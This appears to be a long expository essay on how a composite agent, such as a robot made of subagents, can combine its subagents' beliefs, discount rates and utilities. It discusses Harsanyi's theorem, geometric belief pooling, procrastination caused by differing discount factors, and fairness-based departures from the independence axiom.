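How much this objection matters for subagents depends on who chooses the whole agent's policy. If the subagents choose it themselves, and each can refuse a deal it thinks is worse for itself, they will choose the bet over an equal split, even if their reasons contradict each other. Critch and Russell's theorem then describes the result better than a fixed sum does. A designer who chooses the policy for the subagents is more like Mongin's observer. If the designer thinks that a red cake and a green one are equally likely, the designer will value the bet at 15 for each subagent and the split at 20, and so has good reason to overrule them.

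### Giving the whole one set of beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues restrict the Pareto condition to rule out spurious agreement. The whole has to share the subagents' indifference between two acts only when all the subagents agree on the probabilities of the acts' outcomes. This excludes the duel and the bet on E. They prove that the restricted condition holds exactly when the whole's utility is a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities plus a constant, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with belief weights that add up to 1.

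The condition only covers events whose probabilities all the subagents agree on, yet it surprisingly still constrains the whole's beliefs. Suppose all the subagents give an event F a probability of one half. Then they are all indifferent between getting outcome x if F happens and y if it doesn't, and getting y if F happens and x if it doesn't. The whole must be indifferent too, so it must also give F a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues use the rich supply of events in Savage's theory to show that the whole's probability for any event is a weighted average of the subagents' probabilities. With equal weights, the whole gives E a probability of 0.5 and refuses the bet with a loss of 8.

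Averaging can go wrong when each subagent has its own evidence. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks both whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Suppose one ball in ten is white and both people draw a white one. Each thinks the other probably drew a black one, so each gives "even" a probability of 0.1, and the average is also 0.1. But the observer knows that only someone who drew a white ball would answer "odd", so two such answers mean two white balls, and the total is certainly even. Unanimous beliefs can therefore mislead as badly as unanimous preferences. If the two people hear each other's answers, each can work out the same thing and agree with the observer.

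Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, finds a further problem that arises when the whole learns something. His version of the duel has three possible states. The first gentleman would win in state 1, where he is stronger. The second would win in state 2, where he is stronger, and in state 3, where he has the better weapon. The first gentleman gives the three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7. The second gentleman doesn't mind dying, so his utility for losing is 0. The average utility is 0.5 if the first gentleman wins and −2 if the second does.

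Now everyone learns that neither man has a better weapon, which rules out state 3. A group could average the gentlemen's old probabilities and then update the average, or let each gentleman update and then average the results. The two methods give different answers, though they should give the same one.

| Method | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, then update | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
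| Update, then average | 0.72 | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Geometric average, in either order | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Not fighting is worth 0, so the duel is worth fighting under the first method but not under the second. A group that planned by the first method and then formed its new beliefs by the second would abandon its plan, although it had learned nothing it had not planned for. Outsiders could exploit this with a series of bets.

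The geometric average in the last row avoids the problem. It raises each gentleman's probability for a state to the power of his belief weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across states. With equal weights, this means taking the square root of the product of the two probabilities before rescaling. Ruling out a state then leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, whether it happens before or after the averaging.

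Dietrich proves that a rule for combining preferences meets three conditions exactly when it adds utilities linearly and pools beliefs geometrically. The conditions are that the whole updates by Bayes' rule, that its preferences depend continuously on the subagents' preferences, and that it satisfies Pareto indifference whenever the subagents agree on all probabilities. This version of the theorem holds the subagents' utilities fixed while their beliefs change, and it fails if there are exactly two possible states. The whole has separate weights for utilities and beliefs, so it can give a subagent's forecasts a lot of weight and its desires little.

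Dietrich's Pareto condition is weaker than that of Gilboa and colleagues because he wants to exclude cases in which people agree on a belief for conflicting reasons. For example, some people may expect a policy to do harm because they think the government's advisers said it would and are telling the truth. Others may expect the same harm because they think the advisers denied it and are mistaken.

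Geometric pooling also has a drawback, because its result can depend on how finely the states are divided. If two subagents give E probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, equal weights give a pooled probability of 0.5. Suppose "not E" is then divided into a cold dry morning and a warm one, to which the first subagent gives 0.08 and 0.02, and the second gives 0.18 and 0.72. The pooled probability of E rises to about 0.56, although neither subagent has changed its probability for E. Linear pooling doesn't have this problem. Dietrich replies that people's own beliefs also shift when they start to consider finer possibilities, so in practice linear pooling is not stable either.

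Geometric pooling and Critch and Russell's rule also differ in how they treat a subagent that gives a state zero probability. Under geometric pooling, if that subagent has a positive belief weight, the whole agent must also give the state zero probability, whatever the other subagents believe. Under Critch and Russell's rule, the subagent loses all its influence once the agent observes what the subagent thought impossible.

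### Could parts of one network disagree?

These theorems were written for people, who have separate brains and histories, but the parts of a neural network may share much more. If the robot's delivery and battery subagents both rely on one component that predicts traffic, weather and power use, they use the same probabilities and differ only in their utilities. Harsanyi's premise of shared beliefs then holds, and the subagents have no disagreement about probabilities to bet on.

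Subagents could still come to disagree in several ways, such as by receiving different information. Suppose the delivery subagent reads the camera and the battery subagent reads the power meter. Even if they started from the same assumptions, they may now give different probabilities to the same event, like the two people at the urn. Mongin cites the game theorist Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two agents with the same initial probabilities cannot disagree about an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge between them. Parts of a network that pass their estimates freely to each other should therefore converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this if each part passes on only its preferred action.

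Different training could also give subagents different priors, and Aumann's theorem applies only when priors are shared. For example, a designer might train two modules on separate data and join them later, or training might leave a subagent accurate only about the events that affect its own reward. These disagreements could last, as Critch and Russell's theorem requires.

Subagents that share a perfect model of their environment might still disagree about what the agent will do next. Russell and Zimdars's Q-learning subagents disagreed in this way when each expected to be in control.

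It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether two parts really disagree. Suppose that an act gives a subagent a utility of x if E happens and y if it doesn't, and that the subagent gives E a probability of 0.9. Its expected utility is

0.9·x + 0.1·y = 0.5·(1.8·x) + 0.5·(0.2·y).

The right-hand side describes a subagent that gives E a probability of one half but cares nine times as much about what happens if E is true. Both descriptions fit the same choices. The second also restores Harsanyi's theorem, because an outcome can include whether E happened, and a subagent's utility may depend on any part of an outcome. Redescribing every subagent this way gives them all the same probability for E, so a Pareto-optimal whole again has fixed weights on their utilities. We cannot tell from choices alone whether the robot's weights shift with the evidence or stay fixed on utilities that depend on E.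 To find out, we would have to find and compare the forecasts that each part uses inside the network.

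## What happens when subagents discount the future at different rates?

Subagents that agree about every probability can still disagree about how much the future matters. This is measured by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay, for example each day. A reward of 1 that arrives in ten days is worth about 0.35 today with a daily discount factor of 0.9, and about 0.001 with a factor of 0.5.

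An agent that discounts exponentially has no reason to change its plans just because time passes. After a day, all its remaining rewards are one day closer, so their present values grow in the same proportion and its ranking of future plans stays the same. Such an agent is *dynamically consistent*, meaning that it ranks tomorrow's actions the same way today as it will tomorrow. But an agent made up of two dynamically consistent subagents can be dynamically inconsistent if their discount rates differ.

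### The agent that never starts work

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example about procrastination. Each day an agent either works or plays, and it has a subagent for each activity. A day of play gives the play subagent a reward of 0.5, and its discount factor is 0.5 because the pleasure of play is mostly felt that day. A day of work gives the work subagent a reward of 0.3, and its discount factor is 0.9 because the benefits of work come later. The agent as a whole adds the two subagents' values with equal weights.

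| Plan | Play subagent | Work subagent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onward. Today, play adds 0.5 to the sum and work adds 0.3. Valued from today, play tomorrow adds only 0.25 and work tomorrow adds 0.27, and work adds more than play on every later day.

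But when tomorrow arrives, the agent does the same sum again. Play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so it plays and plans to start work the day after. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans. Foresight doesn't help, because even if the agent knows that it will play tomorrow, playing today still adds more than working today.

Outsiders could exploit this agent. Suppose someone sells a device that forces it to work from tomorrow on. The agent expects 3.20 with the device and 1.00 without it, so it would pay up to 2.20 for it. The next morning, working from now on is worth 3.00 and playing for one more day first is worth 3.20, so the agent would pay up to 0.20 to postpone the device by a day, and it would pay again the morning after. This is a money pump like Gustafsson's, although the agent's preferences on any one day satisfy all four expected-utility axioms.

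### Why one discount factor isn't enough

Pitis proves that the problem is general. His theorem has four conditions:

- The subagents and the whole all satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
- They are all dynamically consistent.
- The whole satisfies Pareto indifference.
- The rule that forms the whole's preferences works for every possible list of subagents' preferences, and every subagent makes some difference to the result.

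No rule meets all four conditions if the agent has at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two. The proof also assumes that the whole agent is memoryless, meaning that its ranking of possible futures depends on its current state and not on how it got there.

Dynamic consistency and the expected-utility axioms imply that an agent's value for a plan is today's reward plus a discount factor times the value of the rest of the plan. The whole agent must therefore have its own discount factor. Pitis's proof uses lotteries to work out what that factor would have to be, as his numerical example illustrates. Suppose three prospects could begin tomorrow, and each subagent values them as it will tomorrow.

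| Prospect | Play subagent | Work subagent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for one day, then always work | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1/2 chance of always playing, 1/2 of always working | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1/10 chance of always playing, 9/10 of always working | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The play subagent is indifferent between the first two rows, so the gap of 1.2 between them comes entirely from the work subagent. The work subagent discounts that gap to 0.9 of its size when evaluating it today, so the whole agent must have a discount factor of 0.9. The work subagent is indifferent between the first and last rows, so the gap of 0.4 between them comes entirely from the play subagent, which halves it. The whole agent must therefore also have a discount factor of 0.5. Changing the weights would not resolve this conflict, because it changes each gap by the same proportion today and tomorrow.

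The whole agent needs two discount factors at once, as it needed two probabilities for event E. If the subagents share a discount factor, the contradiction disappears, and an ordinary reward can represent the weighted sum, as in Skalse and Abate's theorem.

### A whole that remembers

Pitis's solution drops the assumption that the whole agent is memoryless. After every step, the agent multiplies each subagent's weight by that subagent's discount factor.

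| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Play adds | Work adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

The agent plays on day 1 and works from day 2, as it planned. Pitis proves that such weights satisfy his axioms for any list of subagents if the agent's preferences can depend on its history.

To learn from a reward that depends on history, the agent only needs to store one extra number for each subagent, which records how far that subagent's weight has drifted. Storing the whole history could make learning hard, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. At every step, the agent multiplies each subagent's number by that subagent's discount factor and divides it by the whole agent's. If the whole agent's discount factor is 0.9, the number for work stays at 1 and the number for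 play falls to 5/9 of its previous value each day. A day of play then has a reward of 0.5 on day 1, 0.28 on day 2 and 0.15 on day 3, while a day of work always has 0.3. Once these numbers are part of the state, the reward depends only on the state and the action, so ordinary learning methods apply.

The axioms do not determine the whole agent's discount factor. Changing it multiplies all the weights by a common number, which leaves the choice between futures from any given point unchanged. The discount factor matters only when someone compares futures that start from different histories. Pitis considers this a normative question and leaves it open.

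The weight on play falls even though the play subagent's preferences about the future never change, because the unit of its utility does. Today it values a day of play tomorrow at 0.25, and tomorrow it will value the same day at 0.5, so its utilities double while the work subagent's grow by only a ninth. The procrastinating agent adds up the new utilities with the old weights. Scaling up a utility has the same effect as scaling up its weight, so this gives play 1.8 times as much weight, relative to work, as the plan did.

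### Groups of people with different patience

Economists found the same difficulty in groups. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, who have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and choose by the sum of their discounted utilities. They can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. The totals are 20 and 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

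Jackson and Yariv call this pattern *present bias*. They prove that a weighted sum always has it if the subagents share a utility function for each day's consumption but at least two with positive weights have different discount factors. Far enough in the future, the sum discounts from one day to the next almost as its most patient subagent does, because the other subagents' terms have become tiny compared with that subagent's. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum values a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its immediate value. This is *hyperbolic discounting*, a standard model of human impatience.

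They also show why a whole can't average its members' discount factors. Suppose three people with factors of 0, 1/2 and 1 have the same income in each of three periods, and consider two changes to that income.

| Change in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Factor 0 | Factor 1/2 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −6, +6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| +2, −6, +3 | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

The people with discount factors 0 and 1 would both prefer the table's second row to no change, but a whole that used their average factor of 1/2 would reject it. If all three people vote, a majority prefers the second row to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third, so the group's preferences are not transitive.

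Jackson and Yariv's main theorem covers every smooth way of combining the members' utilities, not only sums. If the group respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent as they define it, it must discount as one member does and ignore everybody with a different discount factor. The group chooses among riskless consumption streams, so the result doesn't depend on the independence axiom. In *Collective Time Preferences*, they also apply the result to single minds and conclude that decision makers with several "personalities" must be time inconsistent.

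Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion. If a group's preferences satisfy a Pareto condition, are dynamically consistent and ignore the past, then each member's utility must be additive, and the group's must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the group's preferences are also *stationary*, all the members must have the same constant discount rate. Constantine and Patience violate stationarity, which requires that delaying two options by the same amount never changes which one is better, judged at a single moment.

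### What fails and what survives

Millner and Heal (2018) argue in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that a composite agent with diverse discount factors need not keep abandoning its plans, although these results seem to show that it must. They say the mistake comes from combining separate properties under one name. They distinguish dynamic consistency, which they call time consistency, from stationarity and from *time invariance*, which requires the agent to rank futures in the same way whatever the date. Any two of the three imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance, so their theorem does not rule out a composite agent that is dynamically consistent but whose preferences depend on the date.

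Millner and Heal study weighted sums in which at least two members with different discount factors always have positive weight. They show that such a sum is dynamically consistent only if each member's weight is proportional to its starting weight times its discount factor raised to the power of the time elapsed. The sum is time invariant only if the weights are constant, so it can't be both. Pitis's solution uses the same shifting weights, which Millner and Heal had found five years earlier for streams of consumption.

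They also prove that the shifting weights are equivalent to constant weights if each member's utility covers its whole life, including the past, and always discounts from the same starting date. The past terms can't change, so they don't affect any choice, and the future terms have the same ratios as under the shifting weights.

Harsanyi's theorem still applies if its outcomes are complete histories, as Hänni's are. The whole agent then maximises a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities for complete histories, with weights fixed at the start. Two more convenient designs fail: replacing the sum with a memoryless reward, and having the agent make a fresh plan each day with its original weights.

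In a laboratory experiment by Jackson and Yariv, subjects chose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed present bias, and less than 2% were time consistent. Millner and Heal object that each subject made one-off choices between fixed consumption streams and never had to reconsider a plan, so the experiment shows only that the preferences were not stationary. They also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which rejected a single shared discount factor but found considerable support for weights that shift with time.

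### How long should the first day's weights last?

Dynamic consistency gives the starting date a special status. Millner and Heal defend this with a story about twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and spends hers, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner with time-invariant preferences sees two sisters with unequal savings and divides what remains equally, so Bertha pays for Ada's spending. A dynamically consistent planner leaves Bertha's savings alone. Millner and Heal think most people would side with the second planner.

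They find time invariance more plausible for successive generations deciding how fast to extract a country's oil, since each generation makes its own decision and past citizens have no vote. Subagents that persist unchanged resemble the twins, while subagents that training keeps replacing or rewriting are more like the generations.

Pitis also worries that an agent would have to follow its first day's preferences forever. One compromise is to reset the extra numbers to 1 every N steps, so that the procrastinator plays once every N days. The other, *historical discounting*, moves the numbers slightly back towards their starting values at each step, so that the influence of earlier days fades.

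He tests historical discounting on an agent whose tastes change over the first ten days, after which it values an occasional day of play in the long run. If the agent ignores its past weights, the result is worth 2.635 by the first day's standards. If it keeps them forever, the result is worth 3.200, but the agent never plays again, even though its tastes have changed. If it keeps 90% of the old value at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, for 3.105, which preserves most of the first day's plan while giving some weight to later preferences.

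### Subagents with long and short horizons

Suppose a warehouse robot has one subagent that cares about today's deliveries, with a discount factor of 0.5, and another that cares about the condition of its motors, with a factor of 0.9. With the same rewards as in Pitis's example, a robot that makes a new plan each morning will schedule maintenance for tomorrow and cancel it when tomorrow comes. Its long-range plans will look more patient than its behaviour, so asking it about next month would be a poor way to predict what it will do then.

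If the robot keeps its original weights instead, it will deliver on the first day and do maintenance after that. After ten days, the delivery subagent's effective weight relative to the motor subagent's has fallen to about 1/357 of what it was. A designer can calculate these changes in advance, whereas weight changes caused by differing beliefs depend on what the agent observes.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent whose subagents discount at different rates needs little memory. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million once and then earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Expanding immediately gives them a combined discounted value of $13 million, and never expanding gives $13.5 million. The best plan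 is to wait exactly two years and then expand, for about $14.1 million. An agent that made a fresh plan each year would always want to wait two more years, so it would never expand. Alice and Bob receive identical payments, so the problem comes only from their different discount factors.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent can always maximise the sum with a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far. If the discount factors are not too close together, an algorithm can find such a policy efficiently. In the long run, the policy optimises for the most patient subagent and uses the others' rewards, in order of patience, only to break ties. Requiring a memoryless policy gives up value and doesn't make the problem easier. Deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

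*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the tasks of tool-using agents with a separate discount factor for each objective and a policy that depends on the current state. Such a policy can carry out the best weighted compromise only if the state includes a step count or something equivalent. The agent also needs a rule for when the count begins. If the warehouse robot's count restarts each morning when it is switched on, the robot will treat every day as the first and never service its motors.

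## Can the whole reject the independence axiom for the sake of fairness among its subagents?

Differences in belief or patience among subagents can stop a composite agent from acting on one fixed weighted sum of their utilities, even if nobody intends this. A designer might also give up the sum on purpose so that every subagent gets a fair chance, but would then have to reject the independence axiom or another of Harsanyi's premises.

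### A chance for each subagent

The economist Peter Diamond raised the objection in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's 1955 paper. He described a government with one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to one of them or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If society cares about both citizens equally, independence makes the two policies equally good. Diamond and Sen found this unacceptable because it means that only the result matters, not the process that led to it.

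The robot faces the same choice if it has only enough power left for one job. It can deliver the parcel, return to the charger, or let a fair coin decide. E1 and E2 are the expected utilities of the delivery and battery subagents.

| Option | E1 | E2 | E1 + E2 | E1 × E2 | E1 + E2 + E1 × E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

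A whole that adds its subagents' expected utilities is indifferent among the three options. Like the Nash bargainer, a whole that multiplies them violates independence, because it prefers the coin flip, but satisfies Pareto indifference.

The multiplying whole also satisfies weak Pareto, since the product rises if both subagents gain. But it violates strong Pareto when one subagent gets 0 from every option. If the charger is broken, E2 is 0 whatever the robot does, so every option scores 0 and the robot no longer cares whether it delivers the parcel. The formula in the last column avoids this problem and still favours the coin.

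The robot with a bonus for doing both jobs also multiplied utilities, but it did so within each outcome and then averaged the products. This kept independence and broke Pareto indifference. A whole that averages each subagent's utility first and then multiplies the averages cares only about each subagent's chance of success, not whether they succeed together or separately.

### What is a fair chance worth?

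In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), Epstein and Segal worked out the general form of a preference for fair chances. They kept the expected-utility axioms for the group's members and required the group to satisfy strong Pareto and continuity, but replaced the group's independence axiom with two other conditions.

If the group is indifferent between two lotteries, *mixture symmetry* requires it to be indifferent between mixing them one to two and mixing them two to one. If, in addition, some members prefer the first lottery and others prefer the second, *randomisation preference* requires the group to strictly prefer an even mixture to either lottery.

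Epstein and Segal prove that the group meets all these conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities with two properties. The function must rise whenever a member gains and nobody loses, and it must score the midpoint between two equally good combinations of expected utilities above either of them. The formula in the last column of the table is an example. The quadratic form comes from mixture symmetry. As the odds in a mixture of two lotteries change, a quadratic score follows a parabola, and if the two lotteries score equally, the parabola is symmetric about the even mixture.

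A designer must make more choices under this rule than under Harsanyi's. With two subagents, a weighted sum has one free ratio, while a quadratic function has five coefficients and so four free ratios. These ratios determine, among other things, how much the robot will give up for fairness. Suppose that tossing the coin takes time, so that each subagent's chance of success is x instead of 0.5. With the formula in the last column, the robot still prefers the toss to a certain delivery if 2x + x² is more than 1, that is, if x is above about 0.41.

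The plain product is much more extreme. A guaranteed delivery that satisfies only one subagent scores 0, so the robot would rather give each subagent a 1% chance of being satisfied.

With three subagents the product isn't quadratic, and it violates mixture symmetry. Two lotteries that give the subagents (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) both score 0.032. A mixture that gives the first lottery twice the probability of the second scores about 0.043, while the mixture with those probabilities swapped scores about 0.044. Anyone who finds mixture symmetry compelling has a reason to reject the product.

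### The couple who might move to California

In 2022 the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed *geometric rationality*, a theory of rational choice that drops independence. An agent is geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries by a weighted geometric average of several expected utilities. With two equally weighted subagents, this gives the same ranking as the product of their expected utilities. With one utility function, the average is ordinary expected utility, so the theory allows everything the standard theory allows and more.

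His main example is a married couple, whom he treats as one agent. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job offer in California, which he would like even more than Boston and which Alice finds about as good as Boston. The couple decide to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come. Bob already does very well in most possible futures, so it seems fair that Alice should do well in the rest.

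Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following ones fit his story. Alice assigns 0.6 to Atlanta and 0.3 each to Boston and California, while Bob assigns 0.2 to Atlanta, 0.6 to Boston and 1 to California.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
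| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.22 | 0.28 |

The last two rows share the 80% chance of California, so independence requires the couple to rank them in the same order as Atlanta and Boston. They do so if they rank by the sum, but not if they rank by the product.

Critics replied that the couple could do better if Bob agreed to compensate Alice should they end up in Boston, which both might prefer to a move that Bob dislikes. Garrabrant accepted that if the partners can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum and settle the difference with a payment. His argument is about decisions too large for compensation. The subagents of one machine may often be unable to compensate each other, because a battery subagent that loses today's charge can be repaid only if the machine has some way to owe it a later charge.

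### After the coin lands

Suppose the robot tosses its coin and delivery wins. Delivering now scores 0 by the product, while tossing again scores 0.25. If the robot looks only at these scores, it tosses again after every toss and never starts work. If each toss removes a hundredth of the remaining chance of finishing either job, 69 tosses halve that chance.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, identify two assumptions behind this kind of trouble. *Consequentialism*, in decision theory, means that a choice depends only on what can still happen. *Reduction* means that an agent ranks plans by the overall lotteries they produce. An agent that satisfies both but violates independence or similar conditions will, in some situations, make a plan and then abandon it. Peter Hammond proved a theorem of this kind in the 1980s, and it is probably the best argument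 for independence, alongside Gustafsson's money pumps.

There are three ways to choose when preferences violate independence:

- A *naive* agent does whatever looks best at each moment, so the robot keeps tossing.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. If the robot can always toss again, it foresees that it will never act on a toss, so it may as well deliver immediately. This gives the battery subagent nothing, although tossing once and obeying the result would have been better by the robot's own standard.
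- A *resolute* agent makes the best plan at the start and carries it out. The robot tosses once and obeys.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended agents that violate independence by rejecting consequentialism. He argued that a risk an agent has borne can properly affect its later preferences, even if the risk passed without harm. For the robot, that means judging a second toss together with the first. If the robot always obeys the first toss, each subagent has a chance of 0.5 and the product is 0.25. If it tosses again whenever delivery wins, the delivery subagent's chance is 0.25 and the battery subagent's is 0.75, for a product of about 0.19. Tossing again is therefore less fair than obeying the first toss, and a robot that counts the battery subagent's lost chance does not want to do it.

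Garrabrant's couple behave in the same way. Suppose the job offer fails and somebody offers to move them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They refuse, because they chose Atlanta on account of Bob's good prospects in California. Garrabrant calls them *updateless*, meaning that they keep following the best overall policy, which still takes into account possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. He adds that if the offer had come and fallen through before they discussed any alternative, they would ask what they would have agreed to and do that.

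Bradley and Stefánsson instead explain the preference for a toss by the hypothesis that chances are valuable in themselves, and that a half chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good. They argue that this attitude can justify violating both reduction and consequentialism, and that the agent then need not be inconsistent over time. They admit that an agent that values randomising will sometimes avoid information and care about when uncertainty is resolved. A naive robot with the result of its toss in a sealed envelope would pay to keep the envelope closed, since opening it lowers the product from 0.25 to 0.

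Bradley and Stefánsson use "chance" to mean an objective probability rather than a degree of belief. A computer usually generates its random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, so someone who knew that value could work out which subagent would win. It is therefore unclear whether a computer's coin toss gives the loser a chance in Bradley and Stefánsson's sense, although it does if ignorance of the result is enough.

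In an online debate in 2026, one contributor compared independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before they found consistent geometries without it. Hammond proved that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence. The contributor concluded that an agent can drop independence and stay consistent by giving up consequentialism, as resolute agents do. He first claimed that sophisticated agents are also safe from money pumps, but withdrew this when a reader pointed out that they can pay for something they could have had for free.

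Other readers accepted the logic but doubted that giving up consequentialism is reasonable, since a resolute agent must sometimes act against what it prefers at that moment. Several also objected that sticking to a plan doesn't by itself conflict with independence. They are right, since a whole that maximises a weighted sum satisfies independence and sticks to its plans too. The conflict comes from how the whole ranks the plans, such as the couple's two policies about California.

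### Putting the toss into the outcome

The usual defence of independence is that Diamond's example describes the outcomes incompletely. If receiving a good after a fair toss is better than receiving it by favouritism, the two are different outcomes and can have different utilities. In *Social welfare functions and fairness*, Karni (1996) redefines a social state to include the fairness of the procedure, and shows that a sum of Harsanyi's kind then avoids Diamond's criticism.

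A designer could add 0.25 to the whole's utility whenever a toss decides which job the robot does. The toss is then worth 1.25 and a sure delivery is worth 1, and the whole satisfies all four axioms. But the two subagents care only about their own jobs, so neither cares whether there was a toss. The whole therefore has a preference that no subagent shares, which violates Pareto indifference instead of independence.

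The designer can repair this by giving each subagent an extra utility of 0.125 whenever a toss decides, which makes the whole a simple sum again. Karni's solution works this way, since his social welfare function reflects the members' own idea of procedural fairness. This is plausible for people, who often care how a decision was made. A module trained only on deliveries has no such concern unless somebody builds it in.

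A critic of Garrabrant's example made a similar proposal, that the couple's utility should depend on whether the job offer came. In a simplified version, the couple adopt Bob's utilities if there is an offer and Alice's if there is none. Suppose Bob's utility is 0.5 for Boston and 0 for Atlanta, Alice's is 0.3 for Atlanta and 0 for Boston, and the offer has a 50% chance of coming. The couple value the plan of choosing Boston after an offer and Atlanta otherwise at 0.4, and the reverse plan at 0. Yet Alice and Bob are each indifferent between the two plans, because each plan gives a 50% chance of each city. Once again, the couple keep independence by violating Pareto indifference.

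If an outcome can include anything, independence on its own rules out almost nothing. As a participant in the 2026 debate complained, any apparent violation disappears once the outcomes include whatever the agent was responding to. For example, someone who takes the sure prize in Allais's problem can say that winning nothing is worse when it comes with regret. One reader suggested testing this explanation with a donation to charity whose result the donor will never learn. If the same pattern of choices appeared there, regret couldn't explain it.

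The independence axiom rules out more inside Harsanyi's theorem, because a more detailed description of an outcome makes no difference to the whole unless some subagent cares about the detail. If the subagents care only about their own jobs, a robot that strictly prefers the toss must violate independence or Pareto indifference, however detailed the description of the outcomes. The defence therefore depends on what the subagents want, which is a question of fact in an artificial system.

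### Harsanyi's reply

In a 1975 reply to Diamond and Sen, Harsanyi argued that a principle of rational choice that binds individuals also binds somebody choosing for a group. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he called such principles inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions. According to Epstein and Segal, he also argued that using artificial randomisation for moral reasons leads to highly counterintuitive policies.

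The claim that groups are exempt from the independence axiom is harder to maintain inside a single agent, because the whole is both a group of subagents and an individual. If the axiom applies to every individual agent, it applies to the whole. If groups are exempt, so is any subagent that has parts, and that subagent may have no utility function to include in the sum. Someone who defends fairness at one level therefore has to explain why the levels below still satisfy the axiom. A designer can stipulate that they do for modules with separate rewards, but this would be much harder to justify for parts formed by training.

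Harsanyi's argument also assumes that rationality requires the independence axiom. But a designer could build a resolute robot that prefers fair tosses and carries out its plans, whether or not that robot counts as rational. Nobody could exploit it by persuading it to abandon those plans.

### Would a coalition want to become one maximiser?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the whole already satisfies the axioms. Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, asks whether a group of agents would choose to become such a whole. In 2025 he gave the example of two agents, again called Alice and Bob, whose utilities are proportional to how much cake they each have. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will either give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent about who gets it. If it is indifferent, the slightest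 incentive could lead it to give one of them everything.

He first argued that the best they could do was choose between such mergers at random, for example with a coin toss. After an exchange with readers, he corrected this, acknowledging that a coin toss isn't part of the standard theory either, because an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a lottery to each of its possible results. He added that whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to back out.

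The correction is right about preferences, but it still allows a coin toss. With equal weights, a whole that maximises the sum doesn't care how the cake is divided, so it may toss a coin to break the tie. But it won't give up anything for the toss, and it won't object if somebody replaces the coin with a rule that always favours Alice.

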